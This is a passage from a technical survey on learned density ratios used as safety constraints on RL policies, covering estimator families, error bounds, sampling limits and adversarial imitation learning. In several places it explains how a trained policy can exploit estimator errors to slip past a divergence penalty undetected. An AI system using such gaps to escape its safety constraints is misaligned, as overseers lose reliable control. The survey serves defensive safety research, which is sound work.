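The first three methods give estimates that are too low in every row, and the multinomial method errs in both directions. The multinomial method is a large improvement, with two qualifications. First, the scores in these tests were quadratic functions of $x$, which can represent the exact log-ratio of any two Gaussians. When Srivastava and colleagues substituted heavier-tailed distributions that the quadratic form doesn't fit, the estimates stayed within about 10% of the truth. But 10% of 103 nats is 10 nats, which corresponds to a typical ratio wrong by a factor of more than 20,000. Second, the formula holds for unlimited data. At a point where $q$ has a density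 of one in a billion, the classifier can learn from auxiliary samples that $q$ is rare there, but little about how rare.

Yadin and colleagues show the same weakness in a many-class classifier. They train a network to recognise how much noise has been added to an image. With the ordinary classification loss, its probabilities are accurate only for noise levels close to the correct one. They therefore add a denoising error to the loss, using a theorem that links the gradient of the best classifier to the best denoiser. This term determines how the log-ratio changes from point to point, even where the classification is trivial. With it, their method became the first ratio-based one to generate convincing images beyond handwritten digits. However, the method compares data with noise, so a designer who wanted the ratio of two policies would have to train it on each policy and divide one estimated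 ratio by the other.

### Recent estimators and how the families compare

Most of the recent effort goes into making the chain continuous. Let $p_t$ be a smooth path of distributions from $q$ at $t=0$ to $p$ at $t=1$. Then

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial t}\log p_t(x)\,dt$$

and a network learns the integrand, known as the time score, from samples along the path. For the two Gaussians, slide the mean steadily so that $p_t = N(m(2t-1),\,1)$. The time score is $2m\left(x - m(2t-1)\right)$, and its integral is $2mx$, as it should be. The network has to learn a gentle function of $x$ and $t$, and no step in the calculation compares $p$ with $q$ head-on.

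Earlier estimators had to run the network at many values of $t$ to evaluate the integral. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) writes the time score as a sum of products $h_k(x)\,g_k(t)$, with fixed functions $g_k$ whose integrals are calculated in advance. One run of the network gives all the $h_k(x)$, and summing these with the integrals as weights gives the log-ratio. The paper uses overlapping bell-shaped and similar functions for the $g_k$ because, in an orthogonal set that includes a constant, every other function integrates to zero and only one term would contribute to the result. On tabular data, the method matched the quality of estimators that run the network 75 times and was up to 68 times faster. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) trains a network to give the average time score over an interval,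 which also removes the need for a numerical solver.

According to Chen and colleagues, direct estimators, among which they count single classifiers, are fast but become less accurate when the distributions differ greatly. Score-based estimators are more accurate in that case but take a lot of computation to evaluate. Their one-step method removes much of that computation, which makes score-based estimators the strongest general choice for widely separated distributions in high dimensions. When the distributions overlap well, the older methods remain competitive and are much simpler. For small tables of data or very unequal samples, the best recent evidence supports the balancing loss with trees.

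These rankings may not carry over to safety constraints. A continuous path has the same problem as a chain because the network trains on samples from $p_t$ but must estimate the time score at one fixed $x$ for every $t$. At $m=4$ and $x=4$, the integrand is largest near $t=0$, where the training samples centre on −4. The error bounds of Chen and colleagues also assume that the density stays above a positive constant everywhere along the path. For $m=4$ on the interval from −6 to 6, that constant would be smaller than $10^{-22}$.

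The benchmarks also mostly score averages, such as a KL divergence or the likelihood of held-out data. Errors can cancel in an average, but a policy would exploit individual errors. The benchmarks use fixed distributions, so they don't test the refitting that is needed after every policy update during training.

Estimators that need little compute are better suited to repeated fitting, and a constraint that works keeps the policy close enough to the reference for them to be usable. A policy held to 2 nats from the reference corresponds to the middle row of the first table, where a logistic classifier has plenty of overlap to learn from, though the largest ratios still occur where reference samples are scarce.

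## How many samples a trustworthy estimate needs

A designer who wants to rely on a learned ratio needs to know how large its error can be for a given number of samples. Theorists have proved bounds on this error, but only by assuming something about the true ratio, usually that it never gets too large. That is close to assuming that the constraint already holds. Without such an assumption, a designer can use samples to detect that a policy has moved far from the reference policy, but not to confirm that it has stayed close.

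### An error bound for discriminators

Liu, Sun and Zheng prove a bound for the kind of discriminator that occupancy penalties use. Let $w$ be the true occupancy ratio, $\hat w$ the discriminator's estimate, and $n$ the number of samples from whichever policy supplied fewer. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\,|\hat w - w|\,\right] \;\le\; \frac{2\beta}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\,\sqrt{3C\gamma + 4B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{n}}}$$

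Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smallest and largest values the ratio can take, and $\lambda$ is the minimum curvature of the classification loss over that range. The proof replaces the network with a finite set of $M$ functions, and $\gamma$ measures how coarse that replacement is. The constants $B$ and $C$ depend only on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\gamma$ is negligible, the error falls as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples and reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many.

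The exponent comes from taking two square roots. For any one function, the average loss over $n$ samples differs from its true value by order $n^{-1/2}$, and because the set of functions is finite, this holds for all of them at once. So the trained discriminator's loss exceeds the minimum by at most that order. An excess loss of $\varepsilon$ allows a typical log-ratio error of about $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda}$, and this second square root turns $n^{-1/2}$ into $n^{-1/4}$. The factor $\beta$ converts errors in the log-ratio into errors in the ratio.

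The curvature constant in the theorem is

$$\lambda = \frac{\min(\alpha,\beta)}{\left(1+\max(\alpha,\beta)\right)^2}$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\beta = 1{,}000$, this is about $10^{-9}$. Much of that smallness comes from a simplification. The curvature at a ratio $r$ is $r/(1+r)^2$, as in the two-Gaussian problem, and its smallest value on this range is about 0.001. Liu, Sun and Zheng derive this tighter figure before replacing it with the simpler one.

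Even with the tighter constant, the bound is too loose to be useful. For $n = 40{,}000$, the batch size in the paper's simulation of cars merging onto a highway, and assumed values of $M = 1{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0$, the bound on the average error is about 42,000, or 42 million with the simplified constant. An estimator that always returned zero would have an average error of exactly 1, because the true ratio averages 1 over the reference policy's visits. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take around $10^{27}$ samples. Even if the ratio always stays between 0.1 and 10, the bound at 40,000 samples is 27.

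Actual errors are probably far smaller than this. For example, the linear classifier's error on the two Gaussians shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. *Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation* (2026), which analyses the boosting loss, also obtains a faster rate than the square-root rate for the first step of such an argument. The theorem is better evidence that the error eventually vanishes than of its size at practical sample sizes.

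Its assumptions are a bigger problem for safety than its constants. The network must be able to represent the true log-ratio, which is plausible for a large network, though a larger network also needs a larger $M$. The samples must be independent, but consecutive steps of an episode resemble each other, so 40,000 steps carry less information than 40,000 independent draws. The discriminator must also reach the lowest possible loss on its samples, which early stopping prevents.

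The most important assumption is the upper limit $\beta$ on the ratio. With $\beta = 1{,}000$, the reference policy has to visit every region at least a thousandth as often as the trained policy does, which rules out the regions a designer worries about. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest enforcing the limit by clipping the ratio or by considering only points that the reference policy visits. However, clipping limits the estimate but not the true ratio. If the true ratio exceeds $\beta$ somewhere, the clipped model no longer contains it, and the first assumption fails.

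The theorem also averages the error over the reference policy's visits, but a penalty uses the ratio at the trained policy's visits. Since $\mu_\pi = w\,\mu_{\text{ref}}$, averaging over the trained policy's visits instead can multiply the error by as much as $\beta$.

### Ratios with no upper limit

Recent theoretical work tries to do without $\beta$. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, point out that the limit does not hold even for two gamma distributions with shape parameters 2 and 1, whose ratio is $x$. They prove that neural networks trained with either the least-squares or the logistic loss reach nearly the best possible rate for unbounded ratios.

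They assume a light tail instead of a limit on the ratio. At points drawn from the reference distribution, the chance that the ratio exceeds $c$ must fall at least exponentially as $c$ grows. Ratios above a constant times $\ln n$ then contribute almost nothing to the average error, so they can focus on the smaller ratios. With 40,000 samples, $\ln n$ is 10.6, so they treat the contribution from a ratio of 1,000 as negligible unless the constant is near 100. The two Gaussians don't meet the light-tail assumption at any separation. Their log-ratio is normally distributed under the reference policy, so the ratio itself is log-normal and has a heavier tail than any exponential distribution.

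Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, get by with a weaker condition, that the average of $w^k$ over reference points is finite for some $k$ above 2. The two Gaussians do satisfy this one, but at $m=2$ the average of $w^3$ is already $e^{48}$, or about $10^{21}$, so a guarantee that depends on it may mean little in practice. The method also needs the ratio to be smooth in a technical sense. It has three steps. The first estimates the relative ratio, which compares the trained policy with a mixture of both policies:

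$$\phi(x) = \frac{w(x)}{a\,w(x) + 1 - a}$$

where $a$ is the trained policy's share of the mixture. This never exceeds $1/a$, so a kernel method can fit it. The second step truncates the estimate, and the third solves the equation above for $w$. The result can't exceed a threshold $D$, which grows with the sample size.

Xu, Wei and Ma use the same relative ratio, with $a = 0.5$, to evaluate image generators, and their convergence rate likewise requires no upper limit on the true ratio. But recovering the true ratio $w$ from the relative ratio $\phi$ magnifies small errors in $\phi$, by a factor of about half a million when $w$ is 1,000.

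All of this work clips the tail of the ratio. *Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation* clips the log-ratio at a level tied to the sample size and measures the estimation error against the clipped version of the true function. Clipping is sensible when the ratio is used to weight data, because a few enormous weights would otherwise dominate the average. In a safety constraint, it is dangerous because it makes the estimate too low wherever the true ratio exceeds the threshold.

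Some experimental evidence suggests that large ratios are a problem in their own right. *Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination* (2025) compares Gaussian pairs with bounded and unbounded ratios, and tests whether an estimator correctly identifies the variables on which the ratio depends. The ordinary method seldom succeeded when the ratio was unbounded, even with large samples, while a weighted version did about equally well in both cases. Identifying the right variables is much easier than accurately estimating a ratio of 1,000, so the weighted version's success is only weak evidence that it would work as a constraint.

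### A region that the reference sample misses

Suppose a region has probability 0.001 under the trained policy and $10^{-8}$ under the reference policy, and the density ratio is a constant 100,000 inside it. The region adds $0.001 \times 100{,}000 = 100$ to the chi-squared divergence but only 0.0115 nats to the KL divergence.

With 40,000 samples from each policy, about 40 of the trained policy's points lie in the region, and the chance that even one reference point does is 1 in 2,500. If an event doesn't occur in $N$ trials, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its probability is below about $3/N$, here 0.000075. The ratio is therefore at least 13. Any larger value fits the data equally well, so whether the estimate is 13 or 100,000 depends on the network's architecture, its regularisation and when training stops.

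If the discriminator estimates a ratio of 13, the region's estimated contribution to the chi-squared divergence is 0.013 instead of 100. This error adds only about 0.001 to the average error in the theorem of Liu, Sun and Zheng, because the reference policy almost never visits the region. So even an average error of 0.001, far smaller than the theorem guarantees at any realistic sample size, could leave a chi-squared penalty wrong by 100.

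A region with trained-policy probability $p$ and ratio $r$ has reference probability $p/r$, so it takes $r/p$ reference samples to expect a single visit, or 100 million in this example. Extra samples from the trained policy would make the estimate of $p$ more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty in the reference probability.

### Why samples can't certify an upper bound

The problem of the unseen region remains at any sample size. Suppose a procedure takes samples from two policies and returns an upper limit on the KL divergence that is correct with 95% probability, whatever the two policies are. Suppose also that we apply it to a trained policy identical to the reference policy, so the true divergence is zero.

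If we change the trained policy so that one time in a trillion it does something the reference policy never does, coverage fails and the divergence becomes infinite. To be correct, the procedure must return infinity at least 95% of the time for the changed policy. But 40,000 samples from the changed policy will almost never include the new behaviour, so they look like samples from the original. The procedure must therefore return infinity about 95% of the time for the original policy too. More samples don't help, because we can always make the new behaviour rarer. The same argument applies to the chi-squared divergence and to the largest ratio.

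Information theorists have proved versions of this for distributions over a finite number of categories. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) shows that for any estimator and any sample size, some pair of distributions produces a large error. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) finds that the worst-case error of any estimator is infinite even with two categories. It attributes this to the fact that the distribution of the samples changes smoothly as a probability approaches zero, whereas the divergence jumps.

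Both papers then assume an upper limit $u$ on the ratio, which keeps the worst-case error finite. The second shows that, with $S$ categories, this error approaches zero only if the number of samples is much larger than $S/\ln S$ from the trained policy and $Su/\ln S$ from the reference policy. For 10,000 categories and a limit of 1,000, these thresholds are about 1,100 and 1.1 million samples. Raising the limit to 100,000 increases the second threshold to about 110 million but doesn't change the first.

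If a behaviour is rare enough under the reference policy, its ratio can't be estimated from samples, even when the trained policy produces it regularly. In the previous example, the unseen region accounts for one in a thousand of the trained policy's steps, and the policy enters it 40 times in a single batch. A divergence can also become infinite because of a one-in-a-trillion event, in which case it is a poor measure of danger, since such an event hardly matters for most kinds of harm.

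If a designer fixes a small number of regions beforehand and the reference sample contains several points in each, ordinary confidence intervals give an upper limit on the ratio of the two policies' total probabilities in each region. The ratio may still be large at some points within a region, because the two policies could favour different parts of it.

### Lower bounds stop at ln N

It is easier to show that a policy has moved than that it hasn't, but there is also a limit to how much movement the samples can show. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) consider any method that returns a lower bound on the KL divergence and is correct with high probability for all distributions. They prove that with $N$ reference samples, such a bound will almost never exceed $\ln N$, even if the method knows the trained policy's distribution $p$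 exactly.

The proof compares the reference distribution $q$ with a slightly contaminated one:

$$\tilde q(x) = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)q(x) + \tfrac{1}{N}\,p(x)$$

Since $\tilde q$ is at least $p/N$ everywhere, the ratio $p/\tilde q$ never exceeds $N$ and the divergence from $\tilde q$ is at most $\ln N$. A valid lower bound computed from samples of $\tilde q$ must therefore also be at most $\ln N$. But with probability at least one quarter, $N$ such samples contain no contaminated point and are ordinary samples from $q$. So if the method fails with probability at most $\delta$ on $\tilde q$, its bound exceeds $\ln N$ with probability at most $4\delta$ on $q$, however large the true divergence is.

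*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the corresponding result for when both distributions are known only through samples, as in policy training. With 40,000 samples, the largest divergence that can be certified is 10.6 nats, and certifying 20 nats would take about 485 million samples. Some estimators have this kind of limit built in. Contrastive predictive coding, a common way to estimate how much two variables depend on each other, can't return more than the logarithm of its batch size.

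This result limits a safety constraint less than the impossibility of an upper bound does. An alarm set to trigger when the policy passes 2 nats is well below the limit, so the theorem does not rule it out. The result matters more for a penalty that should keep rising as the policy moves away. A penalty based on a guaranteed lower bound would level off at about $\ln N$, however much further the policy moved.

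The theorem also allows estimates above $\ln N$ and only rules out guaranteeing them for every distribution. For example, the multinomial classifier gave estimates above 200 nats by relying on scores suited to Gaussians. McAllester and Stratos themselves recommend an estimator that models two entropies separately and subtracts one from the other. Its estimates are not guaranteed to be either upper or lower bounds.

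### Averages of a ratio that is already exact

Even a designer who knew the exact ratio at every sampled point would need many samples to average it. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that weighting reference data by exact ratios requires roughly $e^{D}$ samples, where $D$ is the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy. More precisely, if $s$ is the typical spread of the log-ratio over points drawn from the trained policy, then $e^{D+ks}$ samples are enough and $e^{D-ks}$ are too few, for some moderate constant $k$.

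For the two Gaussians at $m=2$, $D$ is 8 and $s$ is 4. The threshold is about 3,000 samples, but with $k=2$ the transition runs from a single sample to about 9 million. Past the threshold, the estimate improves slowly. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies the theorem to rare events, derives an error term that falls as the inverse fourth root of the sample size. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows that with too few samples, the method gets some quantities significantly wrong with probability at least one half.

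The variance of such an average can be much worse than $e^{D}$ suggests. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that the average of the exact ratio over $n$ reference samples has a variance of at least $(e^{D}-1)/n$. The exact variance is the chi-squared divergence divided by $n$, and *Beyond exponential tilting* notes that it can exceed this bound by an arbitrarily large amount. At $m=2$ with 1,000 samples, the bound is 3, but the true variance is about 8,900, which gives a standard deviation of 94 for an average whose correct value is 1.

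The table gives the two sample sizes for the Gaussian pair. The last column shows how many reference samples are needed to bring the standard deviation of the average down to 0.1.

| $m$ | KL divergence (nats) | $e^{D}$ | Samples for a standard deviation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 170 |
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 8 | 2,981 | 890 million |
| 3.16 | 20 | 485 million | $2 \times 10^{19}$ |

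An ordinary training batch has more than enough samples to estimate the average for a policy held to 2 nats. At 8 nats the average is already unreliable for most purposes, although a classifier with the right functional form could still learn the log-ratio itself quite accurately.

Song and Ermon reduce the variance by clipping the ratio in this average, which adds some bias. For the exact ratio at $m=2$, clipping the log-ratio at 5 nats cuts the standard deviation from 94 to about 0.15 and lowers the mean from 1 to 0.32. Their estimate of the KL divergence subtracts the logarithm of this average, so it comes out at about 9.1 nats instead of 8, which in this case errs on the side of caution.

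A chi-squared penalty has the same difficulty with samples from the trained policy. At $m=2$, half of the divergence comes from points at least four standard deviations beyond the trained policy's mean, and 97% of samples of 1,000 contain no such point. A typical sample gives two or three million instead of 8.9 million, even though every ratio in it is exact. Averaging the squared ratio over 1,000 reference samples should give the same divergence plus one, but it typically gives only about 20. The average log-ratio over the same 1,000 trained-policy points, which estimates the KL divergence, is 8, give or take 0.13. With exact ratios, the KL divergence is therefore much easier to estimate than the chi-squared divergence, which partly offsets the stronger protection that a chi-squared penalty offers in theory.

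The usual way to check whether a sample is large enough is to estimate the variance from the same data and stop once it is low, but this check can pass too early. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size at which it will very probably pass, whatever the two distributions are, even though some pairs need far more samples than that. The sample size in their proof is too large to matter in practice, but they also show the failure in a small example. The reference distribution is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is the same count for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a divergence of about 8 nats. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, wrongly indicating that the average had settled. They expect checks based on an estimated KL divergence to have similar problems.

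Another of their examples shows why. The reference policy chooses uniformly among a million points. The trained policy chooses one particular point half the time and otherwise chooses uniformly among all million. The ratio is one half everywhere except at the favoured point, where it is about 500,000. A reference sample of 10,000 points misses that point 99% of the time, and every ratio in the sample is then one half, with no variation to indicate a problem. Samples from the trained policy would quickly reveal the favoured point, since about half of them land on it, but they can't show whether the reference policy chooses it one time in a million or never.

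## Adversarial imitation learning: a discriminator as the training signal

Theoretical guarantees for learned ratios are weak at realistic sample sizes, but engineers have used these ratios to train policies since 2016, often with excellent results. Much of this work is in adversarial imitation learning, where a policy learns to behave like an expert and its only reward comes from a discriminator. The expert is the reference policy, and the occupancy ratio $w$ compares the trained policy with it. These successes are weaker evidence than they look that learned ratios can be trusted as safety constraints, because a ratio can be wrong by orders of magnitude and still train a good imitator.

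### The training loop

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, consider a learner that has recordings of an expert but no reward and no way to request more data from the expert. The simplest approach is behavioural cloning, which fits the expert's action in each recorded state by supervised learning. Small errors then lead the learner into states the expert never visited, where it makes larger errors. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by inferring a reward that explains the expert's behaviour and training a policy on it, but many versions need a full run of reinforcement learning for every candidate reward.

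Ho and Ermon proved that inverse reinforcement learning without regularisation, followed by training on the inferred reward, produces a policy with the expert's occupancy measure. One can therefore skip the inferred reward and match occupancies directly. Exact matching would forbid every state-action pair missing from the recordings, so their method, GAIL, minimises a smoother measure of difference. It repeats four steps:

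1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Take a gradient step that makes the discriminator better at telling those pairs from the expert's.
3. Give each recorded pair a cost of $\log D$, where $D$ is the discriminator's probability that the pair came from the trained policy.
4. Update the policy to lower its expected total cost, using trust region policy optimization so that its action probabilities change only a little.

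"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using about 50 state-action pairs from each recorded episode. On most of the harder physics tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a walking humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size tested, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Behavioural cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, Reacher.

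Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, adapt a proof by Goodfellow and colleagues to show that a loop of this kind converges to the expert's occupancy. The proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round. But GAIL takes only one gradient step per round, so its reward usually comes from a discriminator that lags behind the policy.

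### What each reward does with the ratio

In the rest of this section, as in most later papers, $D$ is the probability that a pair came from the expert. The optimal discriminator is $D = 1/(1+w)$ by the earlier classifier derivation, so any reward computed from it is a function of the occupancy ratio.

We can find the divergence that a reward minimises by writing the divergence as $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[f(w)]$, where $f$ is convex. If the policy spends slightly more time at a point, the divergence changes at a rate of $f'(w)$, so a policy rewarded with $-f'(w)$ moves towards a lower divergence. For the KL divergence, $f(w) = w\log w$ and the reward is $-\log w - 1$. The constant $-1$ has no effect if all episodes have the same length.

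| Reward | As a function of $w$ | Divergence | Value at $w=1$ | Value at $w=100$ | Value at $w=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL: $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log(1+1/w)$ | Jensen–Shannon | 0.69 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| AIRL: $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | $-\log w$ | KL of the trained policy from the expert | 0 | −4.6 | −9.2 |
| $\log D$ | $-\log(1+w)$ | KL of an equal mixture of both policies from the expert | −0.69 | −4.6 | −9.2 |
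| FAIRL: $\frac{D}{1-D}\log\frac{1-D}{D}$ | $(\log w)/w$ | KL of the expert from the trained policy | 0 | 0.046 | 0.0009 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of the two occupancies from their midpoint, and it never exceeds 0.69 nats. AIRL stands for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and FAIRL is a variant that Ghasemipour and colleagues introduced. Some papers also use the name GAIL for the $\log D$ reward.

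GAIL's reward is nearly the same for all large ratios. Behaviour 100 times as common under the policy as under the expert receives a reward of 0.01, and behaviour 10,000 times as common receives 0.0001. This hardly affects imitation, since both rewards are far below the 0.69 for matching the expert. But a safety penalty of this shape would do almost nothing to keep the ratio from rising further once it reached 100.

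The rule above would give a reward of $1/w$, but FAIRL uses a different one. Averaged over the trained policy's visits, FAIRL's reward equals minus the divergence. A policy update treats the reward as fixed, though, and the fixed reward peaks at $w \approx 2.7$ and is negative where the expert goes more often than the trained policy. Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé (2026), in *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the exact gradient for state occupancies, and for this divergence it does correspond to a reward of $1/w$.

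Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that adversarial imitation's gain over behavioural cloning comes from matching the states the expert visits, whichever direction of the KL divergence the method uses. They compared AIRL, FAIRL and behavioural cloning on four simulated walking and running robots, with 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations and three training runs each. With four demonstrations, the two-legged HalfCheetah scored 8,043 under AIRL, 7,924 under FAIRL and −62 under behavioural cloning.

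### Ranking and scale

If such different functions of the ratio train equally good policies, a good policy is weak evidence that the ratio was accurate. Suppose a discriminator outputs half the true log-ratio everywhere. With the AIRL reward, every policy's return is halved, and the best policy stays the same. If the discriminator adds a constant to every log-ratio, all returns shift equally as long as episodes have equal length. Training tolerates a wide range of errors in scale, but uneven errors can change the ranking of policies because a return adds up many rewards.

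Halving the log-ratio makes a limit on the density ratio too loose. A true ratio of 10,000 appears as 100, so a policy can pass a limit of 100 while exceeding it a hundredfold. With a KL penalty, the error is easier to correct, because halving every log-ratio has the same effect as halving the penalty's coefficient. A designer who tunes the coefficient by watching the policy may compensate for the error without knowing it. No single coefficient corrects a chi-squared penalty, because the error replaces each ratio with its square root.

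Imitation is also an easy setting for a discriminator because successful training brings the policy's distribution close to the expert's. Every log-ratio then approaches zero, so even an estimate of half the true value has little error. *f-IRL* (2020) notes that when the distributions match, the optimal discriminator outputs one half everywhere and so contains no usable reward function. Under a safety constraint, however, the task reward keeps pulling the policy away from the reference, and large log-ratios can persist until the end of training.

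Sometimes a policy's return depends little on the discriminator. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5. On Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the policy still earned about a third of the expert's reward, more than behavioural cloning did. The GAIL reward is positive at every step, so a policy gains reward just by staying upright. The same property made GAIL fail completely on a robot-arm task that rewards speed, even with 600 expert demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by also learning a reward for the state after an episode ends.

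Adversarial imitation therefore supports using a learned ratio to decide which behaviour to encourage. It gives little reason to trust the ratio's exact values, which a safety constraint depends on.

### Regularisers that flatten the log-ratio

The largest study of these methods, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), illustrates the conflict between imitation and accurate ratios. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, using 11 demonstrations per task and keeping every twentieth step of each demonstration. They randomly varied more than 50 design choices, including seven ways to regularise the discriminator, and judged each setting by the 95th percentile of average return during training.

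Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall. Gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay performed about equally well, only slightly behind it. This surprised Orsini and colleagues, who had not seen dropout or weight decay used in this field. Agents did excellently on the four easiest tasks without a regulariser, but needed one more on harder tasks and with human demonstrations. Smaller discriminators and lower learning rates also worked better with human demonstrations.

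Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. With common activation functions, the network's output then changes by at most 1 nat per unit of distance between inputs. On the two Gaussians at $m=2$, the true log-ratio has a slope of 4, but a normalised discriminator can only reach a slope of 1. It still ranks every point correctly, but at the trained policy's mean it returns 2 nats instead of 8, a ratio of 7.4 instead of 2,980.

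Other settings that worked well in the study probably have a similar effect. The best weight-decay coefficient was 10, far above the usual values in supervised learning. Without a regulariser inside the network, the best discriminator learning rate was one millionth, at least 100 times lower than the best rate for the policy. A network that learns so slowly tends to stay near its starting estimate. These choices make sense for imitation because an overly accurate discriminator provides little signal for improving the policy. But when Liu, Sun and Zheng used the ratio as a penalty, training the discriminator more fully kept policies closer to the reference data.

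The best reward also depended on who supplied the demonstrations. AIRL's reward worked best when they came from another trained program, and GAIL's when they came from people. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is because GAIL's Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded. A robot may be unable to reproduce a person's timing exactly, and AIRL's KL divergence becomes infinite if the robot reaches states the person never does. A safety designer may want that severity, so GAIL's reward could be worse for constraining a policy even though it is better for imitating people.

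### Separating the samples by irrelevant details

Regularisation can't restrict a discriminator to the differences that matter. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained simulated robot arms from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. In one task the arm had to lift a red block while two other blocks lay nearby in random positions. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising the starting positions of the blocks in the 100 demonstrations. It classified 25 new human demonstrations as the robot's.

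The resulting policy earned a reward of about 30 out of a possible 200, compared with about 165 without the extra blocks. It did much better when the robot's episodes started from the same block positions as the demonstrations. Spectral normalisation helped only slightly. A discriminator has to locate the red block to give a useful reward, and a network that can do that can also memorise where the other blocks are.

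The problem gets worse as the policy improves. Early in training, the robot's clumsy movements distinguish the two samples. Once the robot moves like the expert, only irrelevant features still distinguish the samples, so the discriminator relies on those features more and more. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes how this can lead a policy into states that don't correspond to meaningful behaviour. It also notes that people commonly pool demonstrations from several sources, which creates more accidental differences.

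The memorised positions make the estimated ratio too high. For a safety constraint, an overestimate is normally less dangerous than an underestimate. But this estimate is high whatever the robot does, so it no longer distinguishes harmful behaviour from harmless behaviour. If a designer responds by weakening the penalty, harmful behaviour is also penalised less.

Żołna and colleagues trained the discriminator not to separate examples that should look the same. They took the first ten frames of human and robot episodes, before either had done anything useful, and reversed the training loss on those frames whenever the discriminator separated them at least as well as chance. This raised the reward on the task with extra blocks from about 30 to about 180. The method also needed random image distortions, and without them its reward fell to about 10.

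Another test changed the colour of the gripper in the demonstrations. The robot never produces an image with the expert's gripper colour, so the true density ratio of robot to expert images is infinite at every image the robot produces. A discriminator that relies on colour can therefore be correct about the ratio but useless for the task. Even a perfect ratio makes a sensible constraint only if the designer first removes the inputs whose differences don't matter.

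### Training on replayed data

GAIL needs up to 25 million steps of new experience on standard tasks because it discards its samples after each update. Discriminator-actor-critic, the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, keeps old samples in a replay buffer and trains both the policy and the discriminator on them. This reduced the number of steps needed by a factor of 10 on average.

The discriminator then compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies that filled the buffer. Recovering the current policy's ratio would require weighting each buffer sample by $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{buffer}}$, which is another density ratio to estimate. Kostrikov and colleagues leave the weight out because it is hard to estimate and could make the updates noisy. They report that the method works well without it.

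For a safety constraint, the error is largest where the policy has just started doing something new. Suppose the buffer holds equal amounts of data from 100 successive policies, and only the latest one enters a region, where it spends 1% of its time. If the reference policy spends 0.001% of its time there, the true ratio is 1,000. But only 0.01% of the buffer's data comes from that region, so even a perfect discriminator gives a ratio of 10. The estimate is too high for regions that the policy no longer visits.

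Orsini and colleagues found that imitation works best when the discriminator trains on the largest possible buffer of the policy's past samples. A larger buffer gives the discriminator more varied data, and this benefit evidently outweighs the harm from an outdated ratio.

In a recent application, Bourdrez and colleagues used fresh samples to train a small policy that controls how an image-generating diffusion model removes noise. At every iteration, they retrain a discriminator to compare the states the policy visits with real images at various noise levels. They also tried reusing old trajectories, with corrections for the change in policy, but the corrected gradients were so noisy that training became unstable. The final method matched hand-tuned samplers, and on one set of images it needed up to 18 times less computation than a search over settings. This is good evidence that discriminator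 ratios can still guide training in very high dimensions, but we can't tell from image quality whether the ratios were the right size.

### Weighting mixed-quality data

Offline imitation uses no new experience. The learner typically has a few expert demonstrations and a much larger dataset of mixed quality, with distribution $\mu_U$, and a discriminator estimates $r = \mu_E/\mu_U$, the expert's distribution divided by that of the mixed data. Both distributions are fixed, so the ratio doesn't shift during training. The simplest use is weighted behavioural cloning:

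$$\min_\pi\; -\mathbb{E}_{\mu_U}\left[\hat r(s,a)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

Importance-sampling-weighted behavioural cloning (ISW-BC) weights each training example by the estimated density ratio. If the ratio is exact and the mixed data cover everything the expert does, this is equivalent to behavioural cloning on unlimited expert data. Discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC) trains its discriminator with a loss that accounts for the possibility that some of the unlabelled data are expert-like.

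Two other methods, SMODICE and DemoDICE, use the log-ratio as a reward. Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dual RL*, derive this by splitting the KL divergence of the trained policy from the expert:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\mu_\pi \parallel \mu_E) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\log \frac{\mu_E}{\mu_U}\right] + D_{\text{KL}}(\mu_\pi \parallel \mu_U)$$

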